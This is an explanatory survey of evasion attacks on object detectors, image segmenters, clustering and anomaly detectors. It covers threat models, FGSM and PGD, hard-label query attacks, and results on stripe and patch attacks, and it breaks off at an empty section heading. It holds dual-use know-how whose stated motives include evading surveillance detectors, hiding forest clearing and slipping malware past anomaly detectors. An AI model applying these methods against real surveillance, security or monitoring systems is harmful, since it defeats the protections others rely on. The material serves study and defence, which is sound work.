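# Evasion attacks on object detectors, image segmenters, clustering algorithms and anomaly detectors

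## What is an evasion attack, and what do these four kinds of system decide?

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained machine-learning system during use, without changing the system itself, so that the system makes a wrong decision. For example, someone might wear a printed pattern to keep a surveillance camera's software from detecting them, or a malware author might pad a program with harmless instructions until a scanner passes it. Research on evasion predates modern neural networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date its beginnings to 2004, when researchers studied how spammers could alter messages to get past simple filters.

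Most of the writing since then concerns image classifiers, which give one label to each picture. An object detector instead draws a box around each thing it finds in an image and names it. An image segmenter assigns a class to every pixel. A clustering algorithm sorts items into groups without labels. An anomaly detector scores how unusual an input looks and raises an alarm if the score is high enough.

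In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data from which a system learns its rule, so that it learns a wrong one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places poisoning during training and evasion after deployment. This distinction is less clear for clustering, because many clustering algorithms learn their groups from the same data they sort. The meaning of "evasion" also varies a little. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) equates evasion with false negatives, such as malware that passes as harmless. The broader sense covers any wrong decision the attacker causes, such as when a detector reports a nonexistent pedestrian or misses a real one.

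### The threat model

Whether a system resists evasion depends on the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture.

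An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as reading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that a targeted success is also an untargeted one, so papers that propose attacks tend to report targeted results and papers that propose defences tend to report untargeted ones. The term can mislead readers of the older literature, because Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for an attack on particular inputs, whatever wrong answer results.

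Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its trained weights. A black-box attacker knows only what the model returns to queries, which in a hard-label attack is the final decision without confidence scores. A grey-box attacker knows part of the model, such as its type but not its weights.

An attacker without the weights can still use white-box methods on a surrogate, a model the attacker owns and uses in place of the one under attack. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes the procedure. The attacker collects data from a source like the one behind the original training set, submits it to the target system and records the labels that come back. The attacker then trains the surrogate with those labels and computes the perturbation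 on it. If the perturbation also fools the target, it has transferred between models. A universal perturbation instead works across inputs, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a single transform that confuses the model on all or most of them.

Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should assume the attacker knows about the defence. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that defenders should assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something easy to replace, like a key. An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker must build it after the defence is final, so a defence that changes afterwards needs a fresh attack. The same paper recommends scoring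 each image by the best of several attacks. For example, suppose one attack fools a model on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. The model's accuracy is 50% against either attack alone, but 0% against an attacker who can choose between them for each image.

The attacker's main capability, in most image research, is a perturbation budget, written ε. It caps the size of the difference δ between the altered input and the original, and there are several ways to measure that size:

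- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than 8 levels.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. It allows a large change in one place if the attacker economises elsewhere.
- The ℓ0 norm counts the altered pixels and ignores how far each one moves.

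A printed patch fits none of these very well. It confines the attacker to one region and allows any colour inside it.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test. A system that fails under tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones, though passing is much weaker evidence that it will withstand them. Norm budgets may make little sense for inputs other than images. A malware author does not care how much a program changes as long as it still works. Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker disguising a malicious PDF can add content to the file but cannot feasibly remove any.

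### Why many small changes add up

A shift of two brightness levels out of 255 is invisible, so it is odd that it should matter to a machine. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Consider a linear score

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

over n = 10,000 pixels, with brightness on a scale of 0 to 1 and every weight equal to either 0.01 or −0.01. If the score is positive the system reports a person. The attacker wants it lower, and so darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 2/255 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change now pushes the same way, and the total shift is

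$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \frac{2}{255} \approx 0.78.$$

A score of 0.5 falls to −0.28, and the detector no longer reports the person. If the attacker had raised or lowered each pixel at random, the effects on the score would mostly have cancelled out, and the score would typically have shifted by about 0.008, a hundredth as much. This is why a system can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

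In general, the shift is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n, provided the weights do not shrink as the image grows, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels there are. With more than two classes, the decision is wrong once the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus that of the highest-scoring wrong class, falls below zero.

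Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. Later evidence weakens this claim. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its attacked version generally lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is more non-linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum above, which fully accounts for linear models, is therefore only a partial account of deep networks. Small changes to the input still add up in a deep network, but the most effective direction for them can shift as the image changes.

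### FGSM and PGD

With a linear score, the attacker reads the worst direction straight off the weights. With a neural network the gradient does that job. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, where θ stands for the model's weights, x for the input and y for the correct answer. The gradient of L with respect to x gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the error rises as that pixel brightens. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step:

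$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Each pixel's value changes by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For a two-class linear classifier, this is the most damaging perturbation the ℓ∞ budget allows.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

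Here α is the step size and Π is a projection, which for an ℓ∞ budget clips each pixel's change to at most ε in either direction. With ε = 8 and α = 2, if four steps have raised a pixel by 8, a fifth step up would bring the increase to 10, and Π reduces it to 8. The attack normally starts from a random point inside the budget, and an attacker may repeat it from several such points. For an ℓ2 budget, the step uses the gradient scaled to unit length instead of the gradient's sign. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong answer and takes steps that decrease the loss instead of increasing it.

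Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one expression:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

S is the set of perturbations the budget permits. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked inputs to make it resist them. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a successful perturbation may exist even when PGD fails to find one. Mądry and colleagues conjecture, however, that other methods that use only gradients would not do much better.

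None of these formulas depends on the system outputting a single label, so to attack something other than a classifier, the attacker chooses a different L. Tramèr and colleagues consider this choice the key component of any adaptive attack. A good choice depends on how the system turns its input into a decision.

### Object detectors

*Faster R-CNN* (2015) introduced a detector that many later studies attack. A network first turns the image into a coarse grid of features, typically with about 2,400 positions. Each position has nine reference boxes called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, so one image has about 21,600 candidates. For each anchor, the network outputs corrections to the box's position and size, and an objectness score that estimates whether the box contains any object. A second stage refines the more promising candidates and scores each one for every class. One-stage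 detectors, such as most of the YOLO family, produce boxes and class scores in a single pass, without a separate step to propose candidates.

Detectors compare boxes using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the right, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000. Their IoU is 0.67. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an anchor counts as a positive example in training if its IoU with a real object is above 0.7, or if no other anchor has a higher IoU with that object. Of the remaining anchors, those with an IoU below 0.3 count as background, and training ignores the rest.

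Several candidate boxes usually cover the same object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box of a class, deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. If the two boxes above have confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, NMS deletes the box with confidence 0.8. Faster R-CNN also applies NMS to its proposals before the second stage, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes.

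Not all detectors use NMS now. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) traces a move towards detectors that learn to output one box per object, such as YOLOv10, and transformer-based detectors such as DETR also do without NMS. But *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) still describes most YOLO-based detectors as reliant on it. An attack that works by overwhelming NMS can't work that way against a detector without it.

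The standard accuracy measure is mean average precision (mAP). Suppose the test images contain two cars and the detector returns three "car" boxes. From most to least confident, they are right, wrong and right, where a box is "right" if it has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a car that no earlier box has claimed. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision for cars is (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83. If the average precision for pedestrians is 0.5, the mean over the two classes is 0.67. Many benchmarks then repeat the calculation at stricter IoU thresholds and average the results. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, warn that definitions differ, and use the name mAP only for the average over thresholds. An attacker can exploit the fact that a false box with lower confidence than every correct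 one does not reduce average precision.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) names security surveillance as a use of person detectors. An intruder would want to evade such a detector so that it draws no box around them.

### Image segmenters

A segmenter decides in fewer steps. The network outputs a score for each class at every pixel, and each pixel is given the class with the highest score. With 20 classes, an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels requires 20 million scores and a million decisions. Each pixel has its own margin, but the decisions are not independent. The scores at each pixel depend on a wide area around it, so a change in one corner of the image can alter labels some distance away.

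The usual measure of accuracy here is mean IoU (mIoU). A class's IoU is the number of pixels that both the segmenter and the correct map assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it, and mIoU is the average over classes. Say an image has 100 pixels, 80 of road and 20 of pedestrian, and the segmenter labels half of the pedestrian as road. The pedestrian's IoU is 10/20 = 0.5, the road's is 80/90 = 0.89, and the mIoU is 0.69, although 90% of the pixels are right. If the segmenter labels the whole pedestrian as road, the mIoU drops to 0.4, while pixel accuracy is still 80%. Benchmarks generally add up the pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing.

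Land monitoring offers a more convincing motive for an attack than driving, the stock example. Segmenters can map forest loss by labelling the pixels of satellite images, and a landowner who clears trees illegally would profit if the bare ground were still labelled as forest. For driving, Yuan and colleagues mention attacks that remove pedestrians from a segmentation, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that real adversaries have much financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

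### Clustering algorithms and anomaly detectors

Unlike the systems above, a clustering algorithm takes a whole dataset as the input to its decision. The widely used k-means algorithm starts from k provisional centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its items, and repeats until nothing changes. The groups have no names and are defined only by their members, so an item's group depends on the other items. For example, the best way to split the numbers 0, 4 and 10 into two groups is to put 0 with 4 and leave 10 alone. If the 10 is changed to a 7, the best split puts 4 with 7, even though the 4 is unchanged.

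Vassilev and colleagues list malware clustering among the uses that attackers have reason to interfere with. Security analysts group new samples into families so they don't have to study every file from scratch. An attacker who writes a new variant wants it grouped with harmless programs, or at least not with its known relatives.

An anomaly detector normally learns from ordinary data alone. It then gives each new input an anomaly score, for example the distance to the nearest ordinary examples or the error a network makes when it tries to reconstruct the input. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm. (AUROC, a common performance measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, is how often a random anomaly outscores a random normal input.) Vassilev and colleagues stress that anomaly detection requires very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. On a network with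 a million harmless connections a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means a thousand false alarms daily, so operators are under pressure to set the threshold high. A higher threshold makes it easier for an intruder to stay below it. Biggio and colleagues describe the classic form of such evasion, the mimicry attack, in which the intruder shapes malicious network packets to resemble the legitimate traffic around them.

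## How does the attacker's goal change when the output is a label rather than a score?

A label can be the output the attacker wants to change, the only output the attacker can see, or both. Someone who wants a camera's software to stop reporting "person" is targeting a label, even if the software also displays a confidence of 93%. Someone who probes an online service that returns only "person" or "no person" gets a label as feedback, with no score to show whether the last attempt came close.

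### Errors that grow and labels that flip

A depth estimator has a continuous output, a distance for every pixel of an image. If an attack makes a car 20 metres away appear to be 21 metres away, a slightly stronger attack may make it appear to be 22 metres away, which is a larger error. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), the attacker places a printed patch in a driving scene and aims to push the estimated depth inside the patch as far as possible from the true depth. Such an attack has no definite point of success unless someone chooses a threshold.

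When the output is a label, the attacker only needs to reach the point where the label changes. Suppose a segmenter gives a pixel a score of 4.0 for "pedestrian" and 3.0 for "road", so that its margin is 1.0. An attack that cuts the margin to 0.1 leaves the label unchanged. Lowering the margin to −0.1 changes the label to "road", and lowering it further to −5 has no more effect on the output.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) measures one attack in both ways. The attack uses scratches on a camera's lens to produce streaks of light in the picture. Against depth estimators, the paper measures how far a target's estimated distance moves. Against 3D object detectors, it also reports how often the target is lost, because these detectors may miss it altogether. An attack on estimated distance can partly succeed, whereas an attack on a single object's label either works or doesn't. In one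 daytime test, an attack tuned to make targets look farther away kept 69% of its depth shift on scenes and vehicles it had not been tuned on.

Object detectors combine the two kinds of output. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) describes each detected object as six values: a class, four box coordinates and a confidence. The coordinates are continuous, but the usual accuracy test turns them into a yes or no by requiring an IoU of at least 0.5 with the real object. If a 100 by 100 pixel box that matches the object exactly is shifted sideways by 33 pixels, the IoU is 0.504 and the box still counts as right. At 34 pixels the IoU falls to 0.49 and it counts as wrong. An anomaly detector's alarm threshold also turns its anomaly score into a yes or no.

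### Most damage or least change

There are two standard ways to write the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem, and Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, set them side by side. One looks for the most damage within a budget:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

PGD is an attack of this kind. The other fixes the damage and looks for the least change that achieves it:

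$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{such that} \quad C\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big) > 0$$

Here f is the system's output and C measures the damage. For a classifier, C can be defined as positive whenever the label is wrong. For a segmenter, it can be defined as positive once 99% of the pixel labels are wrong. ALMAProx, one of the stronger attacks on segmenters, uses this condition.

For a single label, the two problems are closely related. If the smallest change that flips the label is 5 brightness levels, an attacker with a budget of 8 can succeed and one with a budget of 4 can't. The smallest change therefore determines whether an attack can succeed at any given budget. A continuous output has no built-in condition for C, so the attacker must choose one, such as a depth error of at least 5 metres.

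With a million labels, the two problems can have different answers. For example, a perturbation of 8 levels might flip 90% of an image's pixels, while flipping 99% takes 12. An attack that looks for the least change needed to flip 99% will return the perturbation of size 12, even though 8 is enough to flip 90%. Halmosi and colleagues met this problem when they compared ten attacks under a budget of 8. Four were least-change attacks, and when one of these exceeded the budget, they cut its perturbation back to 8. The result is a legitimate attack, but it may flip far fewer pixels than the original did, and it is not guaranteed to be the best one within the budget.

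An untargeted attack on a segmenter would technically succeed if a single pixel in a million were mislabeled, so the attacker also has to define success by the share of pixels mislabeled, the region affected, or the drop in an accuracy measure.

### Three pixels and one unit of push

The choice of what to maximise also matters. Suppose an image has three pixels, all correctly labelled, with margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 5.0. The attacker can lower the margins by a total of 1, divided in any way.

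| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Sum of margins | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Push spent on A and B | −0.1 | −0.2 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 2 |
| Push spent on C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0 |

Both divisions reduce the sum of the margins by the same amount, so an attack that minimises the sum does not favour the one that flips two labels. This would not matter if the three numbers were depths and the attacker wanted the largest total error, because both divisions cause a total error of 1. The sum is therefore a poor objective for attacking labels, although it works well for continuous outputs.

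Ordinary PGD has a similar defect when it attacks a segmenter using the loss averaged over all pixels. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) points out that the average doesn't account for what happens at each pixel, which is why attacks made for segmentation weight the pixels unequally. Real attackers also can't change each pixel's margin separately, because one perturbation moves all the margins at once, some up and some down. A pixel with a margin of 5.0 may be an easy target if its margin falls quickly.

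### Why a label has no useful gradient

PGD follows the gradient of the attacker's objective, which fails if the objective is the number of wrong labels. A slight change in the scores usually doesn't change which class scores highest, so the label is constant around almost every input and changes abruptly at the decision boundary. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundary, so an attack that followed it would never change the input.

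White-box attacks get round this by optimising a smooth function of the scores instead of the label itself. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. It rises as the label gets closer to flipping and keeps rising afterwards. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.04 to 0.004, the loss grows by 2.3, even though the label was already wrong.

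A margin with a floor fits the goal better. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, give the form that a well-known white-box attack, Carlini and Wagner's, uses for untargeted attacks:

$$\max\Big\{ Z_{y}(x) - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i(x),\; -\kappa \Big\}$$

Z denotes the model's scores and y the original label. The attacker minimises this quantity. Once the margin has fallen to −κ, lowering it further does not reduce the quantity, so the attacker can focus on keeping the perturbation small.

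Attacks on continuous outputs can maximize the prediction error directly, without a substitute loss. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) attacked depth estimation with ten steps of PGD under a budget of 8, using the absolute difference between predicted and true depth as the loss. Some attacks work on both labels and continuous outputs. *CosPGD* (2023), for example, applies the same method to segmentation and to optical flow, which estimates how far each pixel moves between two video frames.

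### Attacking with labels alone

A smooth substitute requires scores. An attacker who can't see inside the model but does receive its scores can estimate a gradient through trials, such as brightening a few pixels, resubmitting the image, and checking whether the confidence in "person" has dropped from 0.93 to 0.91. If the service returns only the label, the answer is "person" both times and the attacker learns nothing from the trial. This is the hard-label setting, which *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes as typical for commercial services.

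The Boundary Attack, the earliest method for this setting, starts with a large perturbation that already fools the model. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes how the attack then shrinks the perturbation through a random walk along the decision boundary, keeping the label wrong. The walk takes many queries and isn't guaranteed to reach a good solution.

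Cheng and colleagues replaced the walk with ordinary optimisation. Their idea was to stop asking how the label responds to a small change and to ask how far away the boundary is. Take the original image x₀ with label y₀, and choose a direction θ, meaning a pattern of changes that the attacker can apply more or less strongly. Define

$$g(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda > 0 : f\Big(x_0 + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big) \ne y_0\Big\}$$

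g(θ) is the distance the attacker must travel in direction θ before the label changes. Although f returns only a label, g is a real number and usually varies smoothly with θ. The attack then looks for the direction with the smallest g, which makes it a least-change attack.

The attacker can find g by binary search. Suppose the boundary is 3.7 away in some direction, and the attacker knows only that the label is right at 0 and wrong at 8. A query at 4 returns a wrong label, so the boundary is nearer than 4. Queries at 2, 3 and 3.5 return the right label, and one at 3.75 returns a wrong one. After these five queries, the attacker knows that the boundary is between 3.5 and 3.75, and each further query halves that range.

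With g in hand, the attacker can estimate a gradient without seeing a score. The method draws a random vector u, measures g again in the slightly altered direction θ + βu, with β = 0.005, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\, u$$

If the distance falls from 3.70 to 3.69, the fraction is −2, and a step against ĝ turns θ towards u, where the boundary is nearer. Cheng and colleagues average the estimate over 20 random vectors because a single one gives a very noisy result. They also prove that if g is smooth enough and the binary searches are precise enough, the number of steps needed to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero grows in proportion to the number of input values. That point may not be the best direction overall.

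The attack needs many queries because each step runs a binary search for the current direction and for each of the 20 altered ones. At ten queries per search, a single step uses about 200. On 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the attack used about 127,000 queries per image to reach an average ℓ2 distortion of 4.71. The Boundary Attack reached 5.98 with about 123,000. With 237,000 queries, the new method reduced the distortion to 3.11, still well above the white-box attack's 1.94.

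The same method works on models that have no gradient. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which are common in industry, reach their output through a long series of yes-or-no tests, so even an attacker who knows every detail can't run PGD on them. Each input still has a distance to the decision boundary, and Cheng and colleagues found small successful perturbations with about 30,000 queries per input.

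Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries. *ADBA* (2024) uses the fact that the attacker doesn't need exact distances to decide which of two directions is better. If the boundary lies at 3.2 in one direction and 3.9 in another, one query in each direction at a distance of 3.5 is enough, because only the first returns a wrong label. Other methods search a smaller space of perturbations. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still minimises the distance to the boundary, but over a discrete set of candidates. Even so, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes such attacks as often needing up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries. Besides the expense, this puts the attacker at risk of detection, because a service that stores its queries can look for long runs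 of near-copies.

### A million labels at once

A segmenter that returns only labels still returns one for every pixel, which can mean a million per image. This helps the attacker in one respect. Each label changes abruptly, but the number of wrong labels and the mIoU change gradually. A hard-label attacker can compute both from the returned map and see whether a change to the image has helped, which an attacker who receives a single label usually can't.

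In other respects it makes the attack harder. Chen, Shan and colleagues (2024) describe *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* as the first study of the problem, and they begin by explaining why methods for attacking classifiers work poorly on segmenters. Those methods start from a large perturbation and shrink it while the label stays wrong. A segmenter labels every pixel, so it has no single decision boundary. As the perturbation shrinks, pixels return to their correct labels a few at a time and the mIoU rises, which makes it hard to keep the perturbation small and the damage high. The attacker could require that, say, 99% of pixels stay wrong, but this reduces a million labels to a single yes or no and loses the advantage of having so many.

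Each new change may also undo earlier ones by flipping a pixel's label back, and an attack that adds random noise over the whole image soon stalls. Finally, the attacker may have only a few dozen queries to choose the three million values in a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

The Discrete Linear Attack deals with these difficulties by severely restricting the perturbation. It starts from the clean image and tries to lower the mIoU within a fixed budget ε, so it never has to shrink the perturbation. Every value changes by exactly +ε or −ε. All the pixels in a row, or all those in a column, change by the same amount, so the perturbation forms thin stripes. For an image 1,000 pixels high, the attacker chooses 1,000 signs instead of three million numbers.

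The attack spends the first fifth of its queries trying random stripe patterns, alternately horizontal and vertical, and keeps the one that leaves the lowest mIoU. It then reverses the signs of the whole pattern, then of each half, then of each quarter, and so on, keeping a reversal only if the mIoU falls. With a total of 50 queries, it uses 10 to find a pattern and 40 to refine it, which is enough to test the whole, the halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, and some of the thirty-seconds.

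Chen and colleagues tested it with a budget of 8 on 150 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and 250 images from ADE20K, which are more varied. The table gives the mIoU in per cent before the attack and after 50 queries.

| Segmenter | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked | ADE20K, clean | ADE20K, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 77.89 | 3.18 | 33.54 | 8.18 |
| PSPNet | 77.83 | 2.14 | 37.68 | 10.19 |
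| DeepLabv3 | 77.70 | 1.79 | 39.36 | 11.34 |
| SegFormer | 80.43 | 18.12 | 43.74 | 28.91 |
| MaskFormer | 73.91 | 2.79 | 45.50 | 12.14 |

The strongest rival method left PSPNet with 20.81% on Cityscapes after the same number of queries. Raising the limit to 200 queries improved the Discrete Linear Attack only slightly, from 2.14% to 2.06% on PSPNet.

Fifty queries is far fewer than the hundred thousand or more that Cheng and colleagues used on a classifier, but the two attacks had different goals. The attack on the classifier searched for the smallest change that would work, while the attack on the segmenters did as much damage as it could within a budget of 8. The refinement stage also seems to contribute little. On SegFormer, with 200 queries, reversing signs beat random refinement by only 0.76 points on Cityscapes and 0.83 on ADE20K. With only ten queries, the attack had already reduced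 SegFormer to 18.89% on Cityscapes. Most of the damage probably comes from the stripes themselves, to which these models are very sensitive, rather than from what the attacker learns by querying.

*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, August 2026) depends more heavily on feedback. It alters at most about 5% of the image's pixels but can set each of them to any extreme colour. A program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) proposes which pixels to alter. An earlier version of the method searched the image as a whole and tended to direct its queries at a few large or easily fooled regions. SegPAR works separately on the region the segmenter has found for each class, because road pixels and traffic-sign pixels have different boundaries to cross.

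Song and colleagues also found a fault in the earlier method's reward, which counted every pixel whose label changed from one step to the next. Suppose a step newly flips 100 pixels, lets 60 already flipped pixels return to their original label, and moves 20 from one wrong label to another. The old reward is 180. SegPAR compares each pixel with the segmenter's original output and counts only the net gain in flipped pixels, which is 40. But when they used the new reward in the earlier method on the large Cityscapes images, that method altered fewer pixels and did less damage, apparently because net gains were too rare to learn from. Splitting the image by class largely solved this.

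With a limit of 1,000 queries, SegPAR lowered PSPNet's mIoU on 100 Cityscapes images from 79.3% to 5.7% while altering 3.5% of the pixels. Among transformer-based models, SegFormer fell from 80.2% to 34.1% and SETR from 78.0% to 48.1%. An adversarially trained DeepLabv3 dropped from 71.0% to 42.8% on Cityscapes and from 82.8% to 29.7% on VOC2012, which has smaller images. We can't use these results to rank SegPAR against the Discrete Linear Attack, because that attack alters every pixel slightly.

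Some newer segmenters, such as SegGPT and Painter, return a coloured map instead of labels or scores. They receive an example image with a coloured map of its objects, then paint a similar map for a new image. The colours are continuous, so a slight change in the input produces a slight change in the output, and the attacker can estimate gradients directly. *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (Hu, Ibrahim and colleagues, November 2026) uses this to push the colours of objects towards the colour of the background. Each step takes 65 queries, two for each of 32 random patterns, which are added and then subtracted, and one to check the result.

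Even with continuous feedback, the attack on SegGPT needed many queries. With a budget of 16, an average of 65% of the object area was still visible after 6,500 queries per image, 51% after 13,000 and 15% after 39,000. But the goal was demanding, because the attacker wanted a particular error rather than any error, and the altered image had to work with example images the attacker had never seen.

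### Detectors and their confidences

Object detectors often report a confidence with each box, which gives the attacker more feedback than labels alone but less than a full set of scores. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker sees the final boxes and the top-class score for each, but none of the candidates that NMS has deleted. If the attacker suppresses the most confident box on a pedestrian, NMS no longer deletes its neighbours, and a previously hidden box may take its place. The attacker therefore has to defeat candidates without seeing their scores.

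While a box's confidence score is above 0.9, the attack tries to reduce the box's IoU with the real object. Once the score is lower, it tries to reduce the score instead. To prevent other boxes from replacing the one it suppresses, the attack disturbs a whole region rather than a single detection. It places a square of noise near a detected object and reverses the sign of one half, so that the two halves push the detector in opposite directions. It keeps the change if the objective improves. Early in the search, it tests up to four squares in a single query.

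The attack reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 0.51 to 0.21 on 100 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with a limit of 4,000 queries and a budget of about 13. Square Attack, a random search designed for classifiers that Liang and colleagues adapted to the same objective, reduced it to 0.28. An attack that estimates gradients from the scores only reduced it to 0.49. On another detector, FCOS, Square Attack did slightly better, with an mAP of 0.21 against 0.23.

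An attacker can use fewer queries by computing the perturbation on surrogate models. Cai and colleagues compute it on several surrogates at once and query the target only to adjust how much weight each surrogate gets. They needed 5 queries per image on detectors and up to 20 on segmenters.

Hard-label attacks on detectors are more recent. BlackCAtt, introduced in *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025), uses only the position and class of each box. It covers parts of the image to find a small set of pixels that is enough by itself to produce the detection, then adds noise to those pixels alone. In 62% of the images examined, some of these pixels lay outside the box. Finding the set takes about 2,125 queries per image, but the attacker can reuse the set for different goals.

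On YOLOv11, with visible distortion limited, the best version of the attack removed the detection in 33% of images, changed its class in 22% and created a false detection in 53%. The corresponding rates for noise placed around the edge of the box were 10%, 4% and 23%. False detections may be the easiest goal because the attack can use any one of thousands of candidate boxes, whereas to remove an object it must suppress every candidate that covers it. All the test images contained one detection, so crowded scenes remain largely untested.

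Confidence scores still seem to help the attacker. With access to them, Square Attack removed 27.7% of detections on YOLOv11 under an ℓ2 limit of 4/255, and its successful attacks took 274 queries on average. The Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack removed 17.7% under the same limit. Without confidence scores, BlackCAtt removed at most 22.6%, under a looser limit of 10/255.

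## How are object detectors made to miss, mislabel or invent objects?

An object detector decides whether something is there, where it is and what it is, and an attacker can target any of these decisions, whereas a classifier can only get the label wrong. Nguyen and colleagues sort attacks by whether the detector misses real objects, keeps their boxes but gives them the wrong class, or reports nonexistent objects alongside them. Some attackers accept any error, and others only want to slow the detector down. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) also lists attacks that shift the boxes.

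The loss that trains a detector has a part for each decision. Leaving out the weights that developers put on the parts, it is

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + L_{\text{loc}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

The objectness loss, L_obj, is high when a candidate box contains an object but has a low objectness score, or contains none but has a high score. The localisation loss, L_loc, measures how far the predicted coordinates are from the true ones. The classification loss, L_cls, is high when the correct class gets a low probability. Training lowers all three losses, but an attacker can change the image to raise or lower each one.

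| Outcome | What the detector does | What the attacker pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | Misses a real object | Objectness, downwards |
| Mislabelling | Draws the right box but names the wrong class | Classification, towards a wrong class |
| Fabrication | Reports objects that do not exist | Objectness, upwards |
| Shifted boxes | Names the right class but misplaces the box | Localisation, or the confidence of misplaced candidates |
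| Arbitrary output | Makes any mistake | Usually all three parts |
| Slowed processing | Takes longer to answer | The confidence of weak candidates, upwards |

Mislabeling an object can also hide it. Some detectors have no separate objectness score and instead include "background" among the classes, so they miss an object if an attack changes its predicted class to "background".

### Dense Adversary Generation

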